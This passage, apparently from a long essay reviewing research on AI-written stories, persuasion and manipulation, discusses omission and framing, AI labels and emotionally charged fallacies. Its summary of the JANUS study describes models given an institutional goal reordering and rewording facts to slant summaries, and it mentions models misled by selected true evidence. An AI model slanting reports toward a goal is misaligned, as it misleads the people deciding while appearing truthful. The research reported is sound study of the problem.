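Someone who checks either story sentence by sentence will find nothing to correct. Vera is 81, the roof leaks, and there is no bus. What misleads is the conclusion that a reader draws, that the move is cruel or that it is long overdue, and no sentence states that conclusion. The slant becomes visible only to someone who has the list of eight facts and holds the story up against it. Readers seldom have such a list. (Language models fall for this too: Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, found that selected true fragments led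 most of the 14 models they tested to accept rumours that the fragments didn't establish.)

Neither story mentions money, so even a conscientious person who read both wouldn't learn that £900,000 would buy a lift as well as a sound roof. That would let Leo in without shutting Vera out. Together, the stories make the decision look like a contest between an old woman and a child. Sums of money are hard to turn into scenes, so I expect honest storytellers would leave out facts of this kind too.

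Any eighty-word story has to leave things out, and Vera's neighbour could do so in good faith when writing hers. By Noggle's standard, leaving things out becomes manipulative when the choice of details draws attention away from what matters for the decision.

### Slant that keeps every fact

Omission is also the crudest of these devices. Vera's story could include all eight facts, mention Leo and the steps in a subordinate clause in the middle, and still end with the lights going out.

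Models do something similar when they are given a goal. For *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) invented 160 decisions in fields such as finance, healthcare and law, each with three facts in favour and three against. Twelve model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4, summarised the facts twice for the person deciding, once neutrally and once in the role of somebody working for an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrolment. The instructions stated the goal but not how to pursue it.

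The models included 99.6% of the unfavourable facts in neutral summaries and 98.5% in those written with a goal, but the order and wording changed more. The researchers paired each favourable fact with each unfavourable one and found that the favourable fact came first about 11 percentage points more often when the model had a goal. They also scored each fact's presentation as 1 if it helped the goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it hurt. The average rose by 0.20, equivalent to rewording one neutral fact in five to help the goal. Their example of such wording is describing a maximum of $8,900 as "just $8,900".

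The slant was strongest in media, workplace and finance scenarios, and close to zero for most models in legal ones. Letting a model reason before answering had no consistent effect. It made DeepSeek v4 the most slanted of the twelve models and the largest Qwen model somewhat less slanted. The wording scores come from a fairly small language model, though the researchers checked a sample of its ratings by hand.

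The texts in JANUS were summaries. A story also has characters and an ending that the writer can shape, so a model with a goal could presumably slant a story at least as far as a summary, but JANUS doesn't test that.

This kind of slant is also hard to remove. *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (2026) tested whether models could undo slanted changes to news reports when the facts had been left intact. The changes used loaded words, altered who appeared to be acting, or altered what the report made prominent. Changes in prominence were the hardest to reverse across three model families, and models that correctly recognised a slant didn't always undo it.

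### Changing a story on request

Researchers studying fiction have mostly asked models outright to change the story. Patil, Bavikadi and colleagues (2026), in *From We to Me*, had four models retell 118 stories to make them more individualist or more collectivist. People in a collectivist story succeed together and answer to the group, while in an individualist one a person succeeds alone. Sometimes the model got only a plain request for the change. In the guided condition, a separate reasoning program first identified the passages that expressed the original outlook, and the model rewrote those. An LLM judge answered a questionnaire about each story before and after, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average rise in the score for the requested outlook, compared with the original stories.

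| Model | To individualist, plain request | To individualist, guided | To collectivist, plain request | To collectivist, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.7% | 97.1% | 75.0% | 95.4% |
| Grok-4 | 61.5% | 94.3% | 86.6% | 97.3% |
| Llama-4 | 45.8% | 46.5% | 71.4% | 85.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.8% | 71.9% | 87.7% | 73.7% |

A one-line request shifts a story considerably, and further towards the group than towards the individual. But with a plain request, the model can miss the passage that expresses the story's outlook. In the paper's example, a tale's spring will rise only if everybody digs, young and old. The model left that line unchanged when given the plain request, but changed it to "one determined soul" in the guided version.

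I would be careful with the high scores. The researchers wanted to keep each story's events, but they measured faithfulness by comparing vocabulary, and no human readers helped rate the results. In Andersen's "The Little Match Girl", the girl freezes to death alone on New Year's Eve. The guided collectivist version surrounds her with a loving community and leaves her death out of the scene. That rescue changes the facts of the story, which both library stories leave alone. The plain request produced a version in which the townspeople find her dead, and the paper presents that version as the failure.

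In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models* (Asghari and Nenno, 2025), human annotators judged whether model-written texts evoked particular frames, which are mental structures that shape how someone sees the world. The study used ten frames, including "us vs. them", "strict father" and "nurturing parent". The last two are ideas of the family that, according to a well-known theory in linguistics, also shape how people think about the nation. Five models wrote about 300 short texts, given only the name of the frame. Two annotators agreed 88% of the time on whether a text evoked its frame, and a third person settled the rest.

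About 90% of GPT-4's texts evoked the right frame, compared with 78% for Mistral-7B, 72% for Llama-2-7B, 65% for Yi-6B and 55% for Vicuna-7B, which are all much smaller models. All five did well when they made up their own stories. GPT-4 got ten out of ten right, and even Vicuna got 16 out of 20. In one of Llama-2's stories, in which nobody mentions politics, a father growls from his daughter's bedroom doorway that she is almost an hour late for dinner and may be grounded for a month.

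The models did worse with passages supposed to come from the Bible or science fiction, and about a third of those contained invented details while still evoking the right frame. False sentences can therefore carry a slant as easily as true ones. These are old models, and current ones can probably do this easily. But an annotator who recognises the strict father frame in a story isn't necessarily persuaded by it.

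A story's emotional course seems harder to control than its outlook. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) studied suspense and humour in stories by GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-27B. Without guidance, a model writing stand-up comedy tends to put a punchline in nearly every segment, with hardly any build-up. Telling the models to let the tension rise and fall or showing them a human example didn't reliably help. So the researchers trained a small model on human stories to predict how suspenseful or funny the next segment should be, and used its predictions to guide the large model's writing. This brought the stories' emotional course 12–35% closer to that of human stories, with little loss of coherence.

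One of their demonstrations concerns a worm who lives in an apple and one morning fails to wave to his friends, the toys in a nearby house. The system wrote three middles that lead to the same reunion. In one, the danger comes early and mostly fades. In another, it lasts for two scenes. In the third, the toys have already found him and relaxed when a hungry bird appears. If Winkler and colleagues are right that emotional shifts help a story persuade, the system could be useful to writers who want to persuade, but the study that demonstrated it did not measure readers' beliefs.

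The study barely measured readers' feelings. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, estimated the suspense. The researchers checked its scores against people's judgements, using pairs of story continuations that it had scored very differently. The majority of five readers agreed with the model in 82.5% of the suspense pairs and 72.2% of the humour pairs. Its estimates were unreliable for small differences.

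### Slants that nobody requested

In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) describe the homecomings and festivals in GPT-4o-mini's fiction. They collected 50 stories for each of 236 countries and territories, using one short request and changing only the nationality. In the American stories, the home town's trouble may be a drought or a developer who wants to demolish the old buildings.

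A plot in which old customs save the town has an opinion about libraries built into it. Someone who asked such a model for a story about the town's plan to move its library might well get Vera's side, with a festival on the square, although neither the user nor OpenAI had taken any view on the matter. (This is my inference. Nobody has run the test.)

The national details are superficial stereotypes. Norwegian girls wander into forests and meet spirits, and nearly every Palestinian story has an olive tree. Rettberg and Wigers also found that Palestinian characters "stand" firm, tall and together, while Norwegian characters mostly just stand in a physical place. Any one of these stories would be unobjectionable on its own, but a reader who met Palestinians only in this fiction would know little about them beyond resistance and olive trees.

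This evidence comes from one small model and one request, and small changes to the request affected the results. In early tests, requests that dropped the word "potential" from "potential Norwegian story" often produced summaries of existing novels. Rettberg and Wigers argue that the plot comes from largely American training text, but this can't be checked directly because OpenAI hasn't disclosed what the model was trained on.

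Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, come closer to locating a cause. They cut off each of 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker* partway through and had four versions of OLMo 32B, saved at successive stages of training, write the rest. The first version had only been trained to continue text, and each later one had gone through more of the training that turns a model into a chatbot. A classifier then labelled the main emotion in every sentence.

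Conflict was the main emotion in about 20% of the human authors' sentences, 47% of the earliest model's and 7.5% of the final model's. Neutral sentences made up 29%, 13% and 45%, respectively. So training on raw text made the model more dramatic than the human authors, and later training reduced the drama to well below their level. The final model's pacing was also more even, with 22% less variation, whereas human authors linger on a subject and then jump to another. Three other model families shifted in the same direction.

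The final model departed most from *New Yorker* stories, which had already been through good editors. Li, Zhu and colleagues cite this in answer to the objection that the model is doing what a good editor does, cutting melodrama and smoothing transitions. Continuations of amateur fiction changed less because amateur fiction was already closer to the model's manner.

This is also evidence, and it's better controlled, but it comes from text alone and doesn't show which part of the later training is responsible. Whether flatness slants a story depends on the subject. It merely makes a story about a family picnic dull, but in a story about a strike or a library, it could make a real disagreement look like a misunderstanding.

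Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Storyteller in the Model* that models absorb heroes, villains, underdogs and rising tension from human writing. They suggest that these patterns then surface in ordinary conversation and grow stronger the longer it goes on, pulling the exchange away from what the user wanted. They argue this from research on other questions, such as the finding that training a model on one narrow bad habit can spoil its behaviour elsewhere. They call their work a hypothesis paper and concede that no study they review isolates the mechanism. They also raise a serious objection to their own hypothesis, which is that later training reshapes a model so heavily that it is hard to attribute its remaining habits to the stories it learned from.

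The OLMo results bear on that objection. They fit the first half of the hypothesis, since the earliest model wrote a lot of conflict. They fit the second half badly, because the finished model, which is the kind people talk to, wrote less conflict than human authors did. However, the results concern story endings rather than long conversations. Rigby and colleagues say it would count against their hypothesis if hero and villain roles didn't become more common as conversations lengthen.

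### Can models write the long stories that move people?

Elkins thinks current models can't reliably write good novels, and finds this odd because they had so much fiction to learn from, a puzzle called the AI-fiction paradox. Developers wanted books badly enough to risk lawsuits. Meta trained its Llama models on collections of pirated books, one of which held roughly 60,000 works of fiction, even though part of the plan was rated a "medium-high legal risk" in internal messages.

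She attributes this to three requirements of long fiction. First, events have to surprise readers and then seem inevitable, which is hard for a system that fixes each sentence before the ending is settled. Second, earlier details have to take on new meaning, as when a forgettable dinner guest turns out to be the murderer. A model learns mostly from text that repeats and emphasises important things, whereas a mystery writer hides them. Third, feeling has to build at several scales at once, from word choice to the arc of the whole book.

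The evidence for this is suggestive. Elkins cites a 2024 test, which she acknowledges is a test of reading, in which models judged claims about novels. They averaged 59.8% when a single sentence could settle the claim and 41.6% when it took the whole book. She also cites work from the same year that found model-written stories "homogeneously positive" and short of tension. In that work, building features such as turning points into the writing process improved the stories by more than 40%. Elkins allows that claims about what a model "cannot do" may be claims about how people asked.

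Newer results mostly strengthen that caveat. The steering experiments confirm that even GPT-5.5, in ordinary use, doesn't handle suspense as human authors do. In one story, a girl offers her seat on a crowded bus to a woman with a baby. The human author leaves open whether the woman will accept, while GPT-5.5 has her sit down immediately. But a fairly small add-on got the model to withhold the outcome too. Tuhin Chakrabarty and Paramveer Dhillon also reported in 2026 that models produce expert-level writing when developers train them further on high-quality books. Neither result settles the matter for novels, since the steered stories averaged only about seven segments. I think the evidence shows that unguided model fiction is flat, but it shows rather little about what a determined developer could get a model to write.

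Short stories may be a bigger manipulation risk than novels. The placidity that Elkins counts as a safeguard may well keep readers from being swept away by a 400-page novel with a hidden sponsor, but it protects them much less from a bedtime story or from Vera's story, which needed only about eighty words and no plot twist. The placidity also doesn't extend to every emotion. In the *New Yorker* continuations, the later training suppressed conflict and surprise but left sadness and warmth, the two emotions Vera's story relies on, comparatively stable.

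## Experiments with readers of AI-written stories and AI labels

When researchers give people a model's story to measure its effect, both the text and the belief that a machine wrote it influence those readers. A parent bored by a chatbot's bedtime story may find the plot dull, or may have lost interest on learning that no person wrote it.

Researchers can study the effect of the text itself by giving readers human-written and AI-written stories without naming an author. They can study the effect of believing that AI wrote a story by giving everyone the same story and changing only the AI label, a notice that AI wrote the text, whether or not it did. The two kinds of result are easy to confuse. In most of these experiments, AI-written stories do about as well as human-written ones, but an AI label nearly always lowers readers' opinion of what they read.

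### ChatGPT's versions of persuasive stories

Chu and Liu (2024), in *Can AI tell good stories?*, tested persuasion most directly. They had ChatGPT (GPT-4) write its own versions of stories that people had written for social science research and interventions, using the original studies' descriptions and materials. They preregistered all three experiments, recording their plans before collecting any data. The table compares readers' responses to ChatGPT's versions with their responses to the human ones.

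| Experiment | Absorption | Counterarguing |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | Similar | Lower |
| Study 2 | Lower | Similar |
| Study 3 | Similar | Lower |

If absorption stops readers from objecting to a story, a less absorbing story should draw more objections. In Study 2, ChatGPT's versions absorbed readers less than the human ones did but drew no more objections. In the other two studies, they were no more absorbing than the human versions but drew fewer objections. Something besides absorption seems to have kept the objections down.

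Chu and Liu attribute the shortage of objections to the model's command of language and its logical coherence, which help a story seem true to life. In an article for general readers that the Macau Daily Times reprinted, they describe the AI stories as having longer sentences and paragraphs, with strong links between ideas, and the human authors' style as more varied. Their explanation is plausible. Green and Brock's students circled passages that rang false, and smoothly connected prose gives readers few places to object. But a bland story might also produce fewer thoughts of every kind, including supportive ones, in which case the shortage of objections would reflect indifference. Researchers would have to count supportive thoughts as well to tell these explanations apart.

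ChatGPT's versions changed readers' beliefs about as much as the originals did, according to Live Science's *We are instinctively turned off by stories labeled AI generated*. If having fewer objections made readers easier to persuade, ChatGPT's versions should have changed more minds. The article also describes human-written stories as better at engrossing readers, to the point that "you don't feel the sticky seats in the movie theater anymore", but this advantage appeared in only one of the three experiments.

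The comparison also slightly favours ChatGPT, which had human material to work from. Its stories were compared with texts written for experiments and interventions, which are seldom the ones readers enjoy most. Still, people write those kinds of story to persuade, so a tie is worth taking seriously. University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* reports that Chu hopes public health workers will use such stories to encourage vaccination. In *Your next favorite story won't be written by AI*, Chu and Liu also name misinformation as a risk, which draws on the same persuasive skill.

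### Absorption and the word "I"

In *I, ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) let the writers choose the plot. They gave 100 German students 50 minutes each to write an entertaining story of at most 400 words, each on a different subject, such as a creative saleswoman. They gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, September 2023) the same 100 assignments, then used a program to count words of different kinds in each story.

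ChatGPT's stories were shorter than the students', at about 318 words against 406, and more cheerful. Words for positive emotions made up 5.5% of ChatGPT's text and 3.6% of the students', while words for negative emotions were about equally common. Sentence length was the same for both, so the long sentences that Chu and Liu noticed aren't a consistent feature of AI writing. The most striking difference was in first-person words such as "I" and "my", which made up 2.8% of the students' text but only 0.2% of ChatGPT's.

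In the second part of the study, 380 people read one story each, and the researchers didn't mention AI until the end. Readers of the students' stories averaged 4.90 on a seven-point transportation scale, and readers of ChatGPT's averaged 4.65, a gap of 0.21 standard deviations. The gap was barely statistically significant, and its true size could plausibly be anything from 0.01 to 0.41 standard deviations. The two groups found their stories equally enjoyable, thought-provoking and original.

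Appel and colleagues estimate that pronoun use statistically accounts for 0.18 of the 0.25-point gap in absorption. The difference in cheerfulness explains little. The estimate for length is 0.15 points, but it is so uncertain that length may not matter. A story full of "I" and "she" may keep readers inside a character's point of view, but nobody tested the same story with only its pronouns changed. First-person stories differ from third-person ones in many ways, including how much the narrator confides, and the pronouns may merely show which kind a writer chose. In that case the AI stories' weakness would be easy to fix, since a model can write in the first person when asked.

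GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, so neither study shows how absorbing a current model's fiction is. Results from the time also disagreed. Appel and colleagues cite work by Raffloer and Green, who found that people enjoyed AI-written romance and science fiction more than stories by graduate students. Rachel Son and colleagues surveyed 260 American adults in May 2023 and found no difference in understanding, focus or emotional engagement between a human and a ChatGPT story, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Do people like scripts written by humans or AI better*. However, the researchers made the human story by adding metaphors, similes and vivid imagery to ChatGPT's, according to the University of Florida's *AI- or Human-Written Scripts?*. The result suggests that such additions do little for a story, and it is rather weak evidence about human authors.

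### Six stories and 1,682 readers

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published the largest of these experiments, *Bot or not*, in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026. They used three stories by human authors and three that ChatGPT wrote on similar themes. Each of 1,682 adults read one story with a label, often false, that named either a human or ChatGPT as its author.

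Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that people rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher than human-written ones for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were. People also gave higher ratings to any story they believed a human had written, so the highest ratings went to ChatGPT's stories under a human's name, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). This result is uncomfortable because anyone who wants to mislead readers about a story's origin will choose that combination.

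The study used too few stories to compare human and AI writing in general. About 280 people read each story, so the averages for these six stories are probably quite accurate, but three human stories can't represent human fiction. If one of them was weak, adding readers would measure that story more precisely without making the sample more representative. Appel and colleagues had the opposite problem, with 200 stories and about two readers for each. Their result is weaker evidence about any particular story but better evidence about what GPT-3.5 and a class of students typically produce. The two studies could conflict because of a newer model, the choice of stories or chance.

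The fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran an informal test in which he and three other professional authors each wrote a story of about 350 words and GPT-5 wrote four more. *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* reports that 964 readers took part. They preferred the AI stories overall and couldn't reliably identify them, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. The readers chose to take part and knew that some of the stories came from AI, and eight stories are again very few. The result can't be explained by the human writers being students, but it doesn't show that AI can match a good novelist over 400 pages, since a 350-word story has little room to set up events that must be resolved later.

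### Telling who wrote it

Sears and Weisberg asked another 905 people to read two stories on the same theme, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and to identify the human-written one. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Readers were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*.

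A score of 40% is harder to explain than a score of 50%, because readers who noticed no difference between the stories would be right about half the time. To do worse, they have to notice a difference and draw the wrong conclusion from it. The ratings suggest how that might happen. Suppose that 60% of people prefer ChatGPT's story, and everyone assumes a human wrote the story they prefer. Then only 40% will be right. Nobody has shown that readers reasoned this way, but it would explain how people can have a low opinion of AI fiction and still like the examples they read.

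Experience with AI helped people spot the human author, but knowing a lot about fiction didn't. Appel and colleagues found something similar. On average, their readers suspected ChatGPT's stories of being AI-written only slightly more than the students' stories, and the difference could be due to chance. But readers who had used chatbots a lot in the past year suspected the right stories more often. Presumably they had learned to recognize the model's patterns, and they would have to learn new ones with each new model.

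Suspecting that AI wrote a story may have consequences even when the suspicion is wrong. In Appel and colleagues' study, readers who thought AI had written their story also reported less absorption and enjoyment, and were much less inclined to think a professional had written it. The researchers asked about AI last, so boredom may have caused the suspicion rather than resulted from it. Authors have lost publishing deals after being accused of using AI, according to Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026). If readers guess no better than Villanova's did, a fair number of the writers they suspect will not have used AI.

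### What an AI label takes away

An experiment that changes only the label is simpler to interpret. *Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation* (Messingschlager and Appel, 2022) reports experiments of this kind, done before ChatGPT existed and using only human-written stories. In the first experiment, 325 German adults read about either a couple's last goodbye or a couple late for a flight. Some first read a short explanation of how creative AI produces stories. The others read that the author was Mika J. Baker, born in 1956, who had studied at Dartmouth College.

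The AI label lowered the average transportation score from 4.91 to 4.35 on a seven-point scale, a drop of 0.45 standard deviations. The average reader who believed Mika J. Baker wrote the story was more absorbed than about two thirds of those who believed an AI wrote it. The drop was about twice the gap that Appel and colleagues later found between actual student and ChatGPT stories. The label made no significant difference to people's willingness to share the story, but hardly anyone wanted to share it.

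The second experiment, with 489 Americans, added science fiction. The label again reduced absorption by 0.45 standard deviations for stories about everyday life, such as a family dinner. For stories about robots and distant futures, the drop was 0.17, which wasn't statistically significant. Messingschlager and Appel suggest that people doubt a machine can write about feelings it has never had, but see it as having some authority on robots.

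That exception may not hold up. A later series of experiments used ChatGPT's poems and stories and varied the point of view, emotional tone and kind of character, with aliens, animals and robots in place of people. None of these changes consistently reduced the penalty, according to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes the bias as persistent even when the researchers tried to lessen it.

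Sears and Weisberg found that people with a better opinion of AI gave higher ratings to stories attributed to AI. These ratings don't show that the label leaves such readers unaffected, because people who like AI may be easier to please in general. In Messingschlager and Appel's second experiment, they were more absorbed overall, and the AI label reduced their absorption about as much as it did other readers'.

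A lower rating doesn't always change what people do. Abel and Johnson had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the author Jason Brown. They told half of their 654 participants that AI had written it and led the other half to believe Brown had. Abel reports that participants who were told it was AI-written rated the story lower, but they spent as much time reading it and offered as much money and work to read the rest. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more. If a story has a hidden purpose, this matters more than the rating, because readers who dislike the prose but finish the story are still exposed to its message.

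People also overlook labels. In Messingschlager and Appel's first experiment, 71 of the original 423 participants couldn't correctly identify the supposed author minutes after reading about that author. The researchers excluded them from the analysis, which is reasonable for studying how beliefs about authorship affect readers. But everyday audiences would include such people, so the average effect of a label would be smaller than in the experiment.

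### Sympathy for an invented life

The studies described so far concern fiction that readers take as fiction. In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency*, Shen, DiPaola and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to an invented persona. Their 985 participants each wrote a personal story and then read two others, one by a person and one by ChatGPT (again GPT-3.5). The researchers had asked ChatGPT for stories from its own life. In one example, a participant described a nagging pain that doctors eventually traced to spinal cysts. ChatGPT's invented story described a pain in its own chest and a specialist who finally found a rare condition.

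For some participants, software picked the best match from 1,568 stories that ChatGPT had written in advance. For others, ChatGPT wrote a new story in reply to the participant's own. The human stories always came from an existing collection. The table gives the average empathy that participants reported for each narrator.

| ChatGPT's story | Readers knew who wrote each story | Human narrator | ChatGPT's narrator |
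|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen from stock | No | 4.01 | 3.83 |
| Chosen from stock | Yes | 4.10 | 3.61 |
| Written in reply | No | 3.96 | 4.30 |
| Written in reply | Yes | 3.93 | 4.02 |

Shen and colleagues summarise the results as more empathy for human stories in almost all conditions, which overstates the human advantage. Readers empathised more with human stories than with ChatGPT stories written in advance. But when ChatGPT wrote its story in reply to the reader and the author wasn't identified, its story drew more empathy, by 0.47 standard deviations. When the author was identified, the two drew similar levels of empathy. The human writers were at a disadvantage in these comparisons because they had written their stories without knowing who would read them. A human who had just read about the spinal cysts might have done as well as ChatGPT or better.

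Knowing that ChatGPT was the author reduced empathy by 0.27 standard deviations for pre-written stories and by 0.40 for stories written in reply. Both figures come from comparing groups recruited for separate studies, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. The empathy scale covered sharing the narrator's feelings, taking their point of view and identifying with them, but not trusting them or being willing to follow their advice.

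At the end, participants estimated how their empathy would change if AI had written all the stories. On a scale from 1 (a lot less) to 4 (a lot more), those who hadn't known who wrote the stories averaged about 1.85, and those who had known averaged about 2.16. Both groups expected to feel less empathy for an AI narrator, but those who had knowingly read one expected a smaller drop. This could mean that disclosure builds some acceptance, or that the stories were better than people expected from a machine.

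### Why a label works

Messingschlager and Appel's explanation is that an AI label lowers expectations, and that people who expect little don't let themselves get carried away. Other evidence fits this explanation. Isberner and colleagues changed how readers responded to the same story by showing them good or bad reviews. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) reviews research in which people found a metaphor more meaningful, and understood it faster, when they thought a famous poet wrote it than when they thought a computer program did.

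*Everyone prefers human writers even AI* (Princeton CDH, 2025) reports that language models share people's bias toward writing labeled as human. Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin asked 556 people and a panel of models which of two texts better captured a given style, and sometimes swapped the labels. The same text got significantly different ratings depending on its supposed author. A researcher who uses an LLM to rate stories should therefore remove the authors' names first.

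If this explanation is right, an AI label works more by making readers expect a poor story than by warning them of danger. That would explain why AI labels reduce absorption when Green and Brock's "fact" and "fiction" labels made no consistent difference, since calling a story fiction doesn't suggest that it will be poor. The effect would also depend on AI's reputation as a writer. If people come to expect good stories from chatbots, an honest label may reduce their absorption less, though the Michigan findings suggest that the bias won't disappear quickly.

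A bad review also doesn't help readers identify what to distrust. The parent who asked a chatbot for a bedtime story already knows that AI wrote it. A label saying so would add nothing, and the parent still wouldn't know that a syrup company paid to put the grandmother in the story.

### From engaging to manipulative

Readers like AI stories, often can't recognise them, and feel for their invented narrators, but these findings don't show that the stories can manipulate them. Appel and colleagues, Messingschlager and Appel, Shen and colleagues, and Sears and Weisberg measured absorption, enjoyment, empathy or quality. They didn't test whether a story changed what readers believed about the world. Chu and Liu did, and found that an AI label reduced both story-consistent beliefs and absorption, and increased counterarguing.

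Measuring absorption is a poor substitute for measuring belief. In Oschatz and Marker's pooled data, the coefficient linking absorption (transportation) to persuasion was only 0.05. By a rough calculation, a label that lowers absorption by 0.45 standard deviations would therefore lower persuasion through absorption by about 0.02 standard deviations (0.45 × 0.05). No experiment with a few hundred readers could detect that. If an AI label does weaken a story's influence on belief, as Chu and Liu found, it probably does so mainly in some other way, perhaps through the extra objections or lower trust in the author.

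A change in belief is also not enough to show manipulation, since Chu and Liu's stories could have persuaded people by giving them a fair picture of an illness. Shen and colleagues come closest to testing whether readers would reject a story's influence once they understood it, though they didn't set out to. They ask whether a machine manipulates someone when it uses made-up experiences to draw a particular behaviour from them, and part of the answer is in their own results. When readers learned that the sufferer was ChatGPT, they lost some of their sympathy, which suggests that this part had depended on a misunderstanding. But they kept most of it, and even knowing who the author was, they felt about as much for ChatGPT's made-to-order narrator as for a real person.

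Some of the sympathy that remained may be appropriate. People weep for Anna Karenina, and a story about a frightening illness can be moving and even useful whoever wrote it. The sympathy is more troubling if the narrator goes on to recommend a clinic. Participants in Shen and colleagues' study weren't asked to buy anything or follow anyone's instructions, and they all read and rated the stories in a single session. Appel and Richter's experiment with false claims suggests that an effect on belief can look different two weeks later.

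A better test could use the bedtime story. Researchers could give some parents the version with the syrup and others a version in which the girl falls asleep to the sound of rain. They could tell some parents only that AI wrote the story, and tell others who the sponsor was as well. Two weeks later, they would ask all the parents whether syrup is safe for a six-year-old, then reveal the sponsor to those who hadn't been told and ask whether they wanted to change their answer. A large change after the reveal would be much better evidence of manipulation than a rating of how absorbing the story was.

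## Experiments that add emotion, anecdote or personal tailoring to a message

Two stories on the same subject differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which feature changed a reader's mind. Researchers can narrow it down by keeping most of a text the same and adding one element, such as an anecdote or a frightening word. But the texts in these experiments are often arguments or explanations, and the same sentence may affect readers differently in a story.

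### Emotion added to bad arguments

The clearest experiment of this kind used arguments that were faulty from the start. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, took an existing set of short fallacies from educational websites, such as the claim that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people keep them. They then had language models add emotion while leaving the faulty reasoning alone. (One of the researchers is Klenk, the philosopher of manipulation.)

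The model added either a sentence of personal experience as an anecdote or a sentence prompting the reader to picture something, such as ferrets darting playfully round a room, as imagery. It added loaded words by replacing neutral ones, so that people who "don't like" K-pop became people who "hate" it. The researchers also tried vivid description but dropped it because it often altered the reasoning.

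The main study used 200 original arguments and 800 emotional versions written by four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3. Three native English speakers with some higher education judged each argument. They decided which of five fallacies it contained, if any, rated how convincing it was, and named the emotion they felt most strongly.

Readers saw a fallacy in about 91% of the original arguments and about 86% of the emotional versions, a relative fall of 5.5%. Every argument was supposed to contain a fallacy, so these percentages also measure accuracy. Readers' F1 score for identifying which fallacy an argument contained fell from 0.563 to about 0.48, a relative fall of 14.5%.

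F1 combines precision and recall. Suppose a set contains 40 circular arguments, and readers call 50 arguments circular, 30 of them correctly. Their precision is the share of their labels that were right, 30/50 or 0.6. Their recall is the share of circular arguments they caught, 30/40 or 0.75. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which here is about 0.67. A low value for either one lowers the score, so readers can't do well by calling every argument circular. Chen and colleagues calculated F1 for each type of fallacy and averaged the results.

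| Version of the argument | F1 for naming the fallacy | Convincingness, in standard deviations from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.563 | −0.03 |
| With imagery | 0.505 | 0.01 |
| With loaded words | 0.473 | −0.07 |
| With an anecdote | 0.468 | 0.10 |

On average, the emotional versions were only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing than the originals. Loaded words made readers worse at naming the fallacy but also made the arguments slightly less convincing, so impaired judgement and greater persuasion can occur separately. Suppose a neighbour tells a parent that sleep syrup must be safe because everybody on the street gives it to their children. The parent may miss the flaw in this argument and still not believe it, perhaps because they have a low opinion of the neighbours' judgement. Or they may see the flaw and believe the conclusion anyway, because a doctor told them the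 same thing. Missing the flaw is closer to process harm, while buying the syrup is closer to outcome harm.

The two results are connected, however. Readers who saw no fallacy in an argument found it roughly one standard deviation more convincing than readers who saw one. If emotional wording gets an extra five arguments in a hundred past readers, average convincingness should rise by about 0.05 standard deviations, which is close to the rise that Chen and colleagues measured. The emotion may therefore have done little except help a few more bad arguments to pass as good ones. (Nearly all these arguments were feeble. Readers gave the lowest possible rating 59% of the time.)

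Some of the five-percentage-point fall in accuracy may not reflect worse judgement by readers. In a preliminary check of 200 model-written versions, 89% preserved the original faulty reasoning. The researchers then chose the models that did this best, but even a few altered arguments matter when the fall is so small. Anecdotes are a particular problem because they can add evidence. In one example, somebody argues that ghosts exist because they have had a ghostly experience, and the model adds that friends explored a haunted hotel and "captured some compelling evidence". This is poor evidence, but a reader who finds the new version slightly better than the old one has not necessarily lost their judgement. Because the set contained no sound arguments, it is also unclear whether readers got worse at telling good arguments from bad or just became more lenient towards arguments in general.

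The models were much better at making a text more emotional than at conveying the intended emotion. In the preliminary check, judges found 94% of the new versions more emotional than the originals, but thought 74% expressed a different emotion from the intended one. The judges often disagreed with each other about this, though a second pair of judges also found frequent mismatches. Readers in the main study reported feeling no particular emotion about nearly half the arguments.

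The emotions readers felt were related to how well they reasoned. Their F1 score was 0.53 when they felt enjoyment, 0.44 when they felt nothing, 0.34 when they felt sadness and 0.28 when they felt fear. Fear may have clouded their judgement, or poor reasoning may have led to the fear, since someone who misses the flaw in an argument about a danger has more reason to be afraid.

### Stories about the reader's own life

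If models often miss the emotion they aim for, a writer could leave the emotion to the reader. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people write stories about themselves in a possible future. Early versions sometimes finished a user's sentence by stating what the user felt, and users objected. The researchers then instructed the system to describe events and surroundings but not feelings.

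Participants first answered questions about topics such as their health and daily routine. The system used each person's answers to write the opening of a story, predict how events would affect that person, and prepare a plot. Participants saw only the opening and spent six or seven minutes continuing it. Whenever they paused, the system used the hidden plot to suggest the next few words, which they could accept or ignore. They accepted about one suggestion in six. Participants wrote most of the worry and panic themselves, while the model added settings such as kitchens and streets.

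The researchers tested the system in two preregistered experiments. In the first, with 1,007 American adults, the participant needs a specialist and learns that the earliest appointment is 14 months away because the hospital has lost a federal training grant. In the second, with 894 adults, a cyberattack on satellites disrupts the participant's day.

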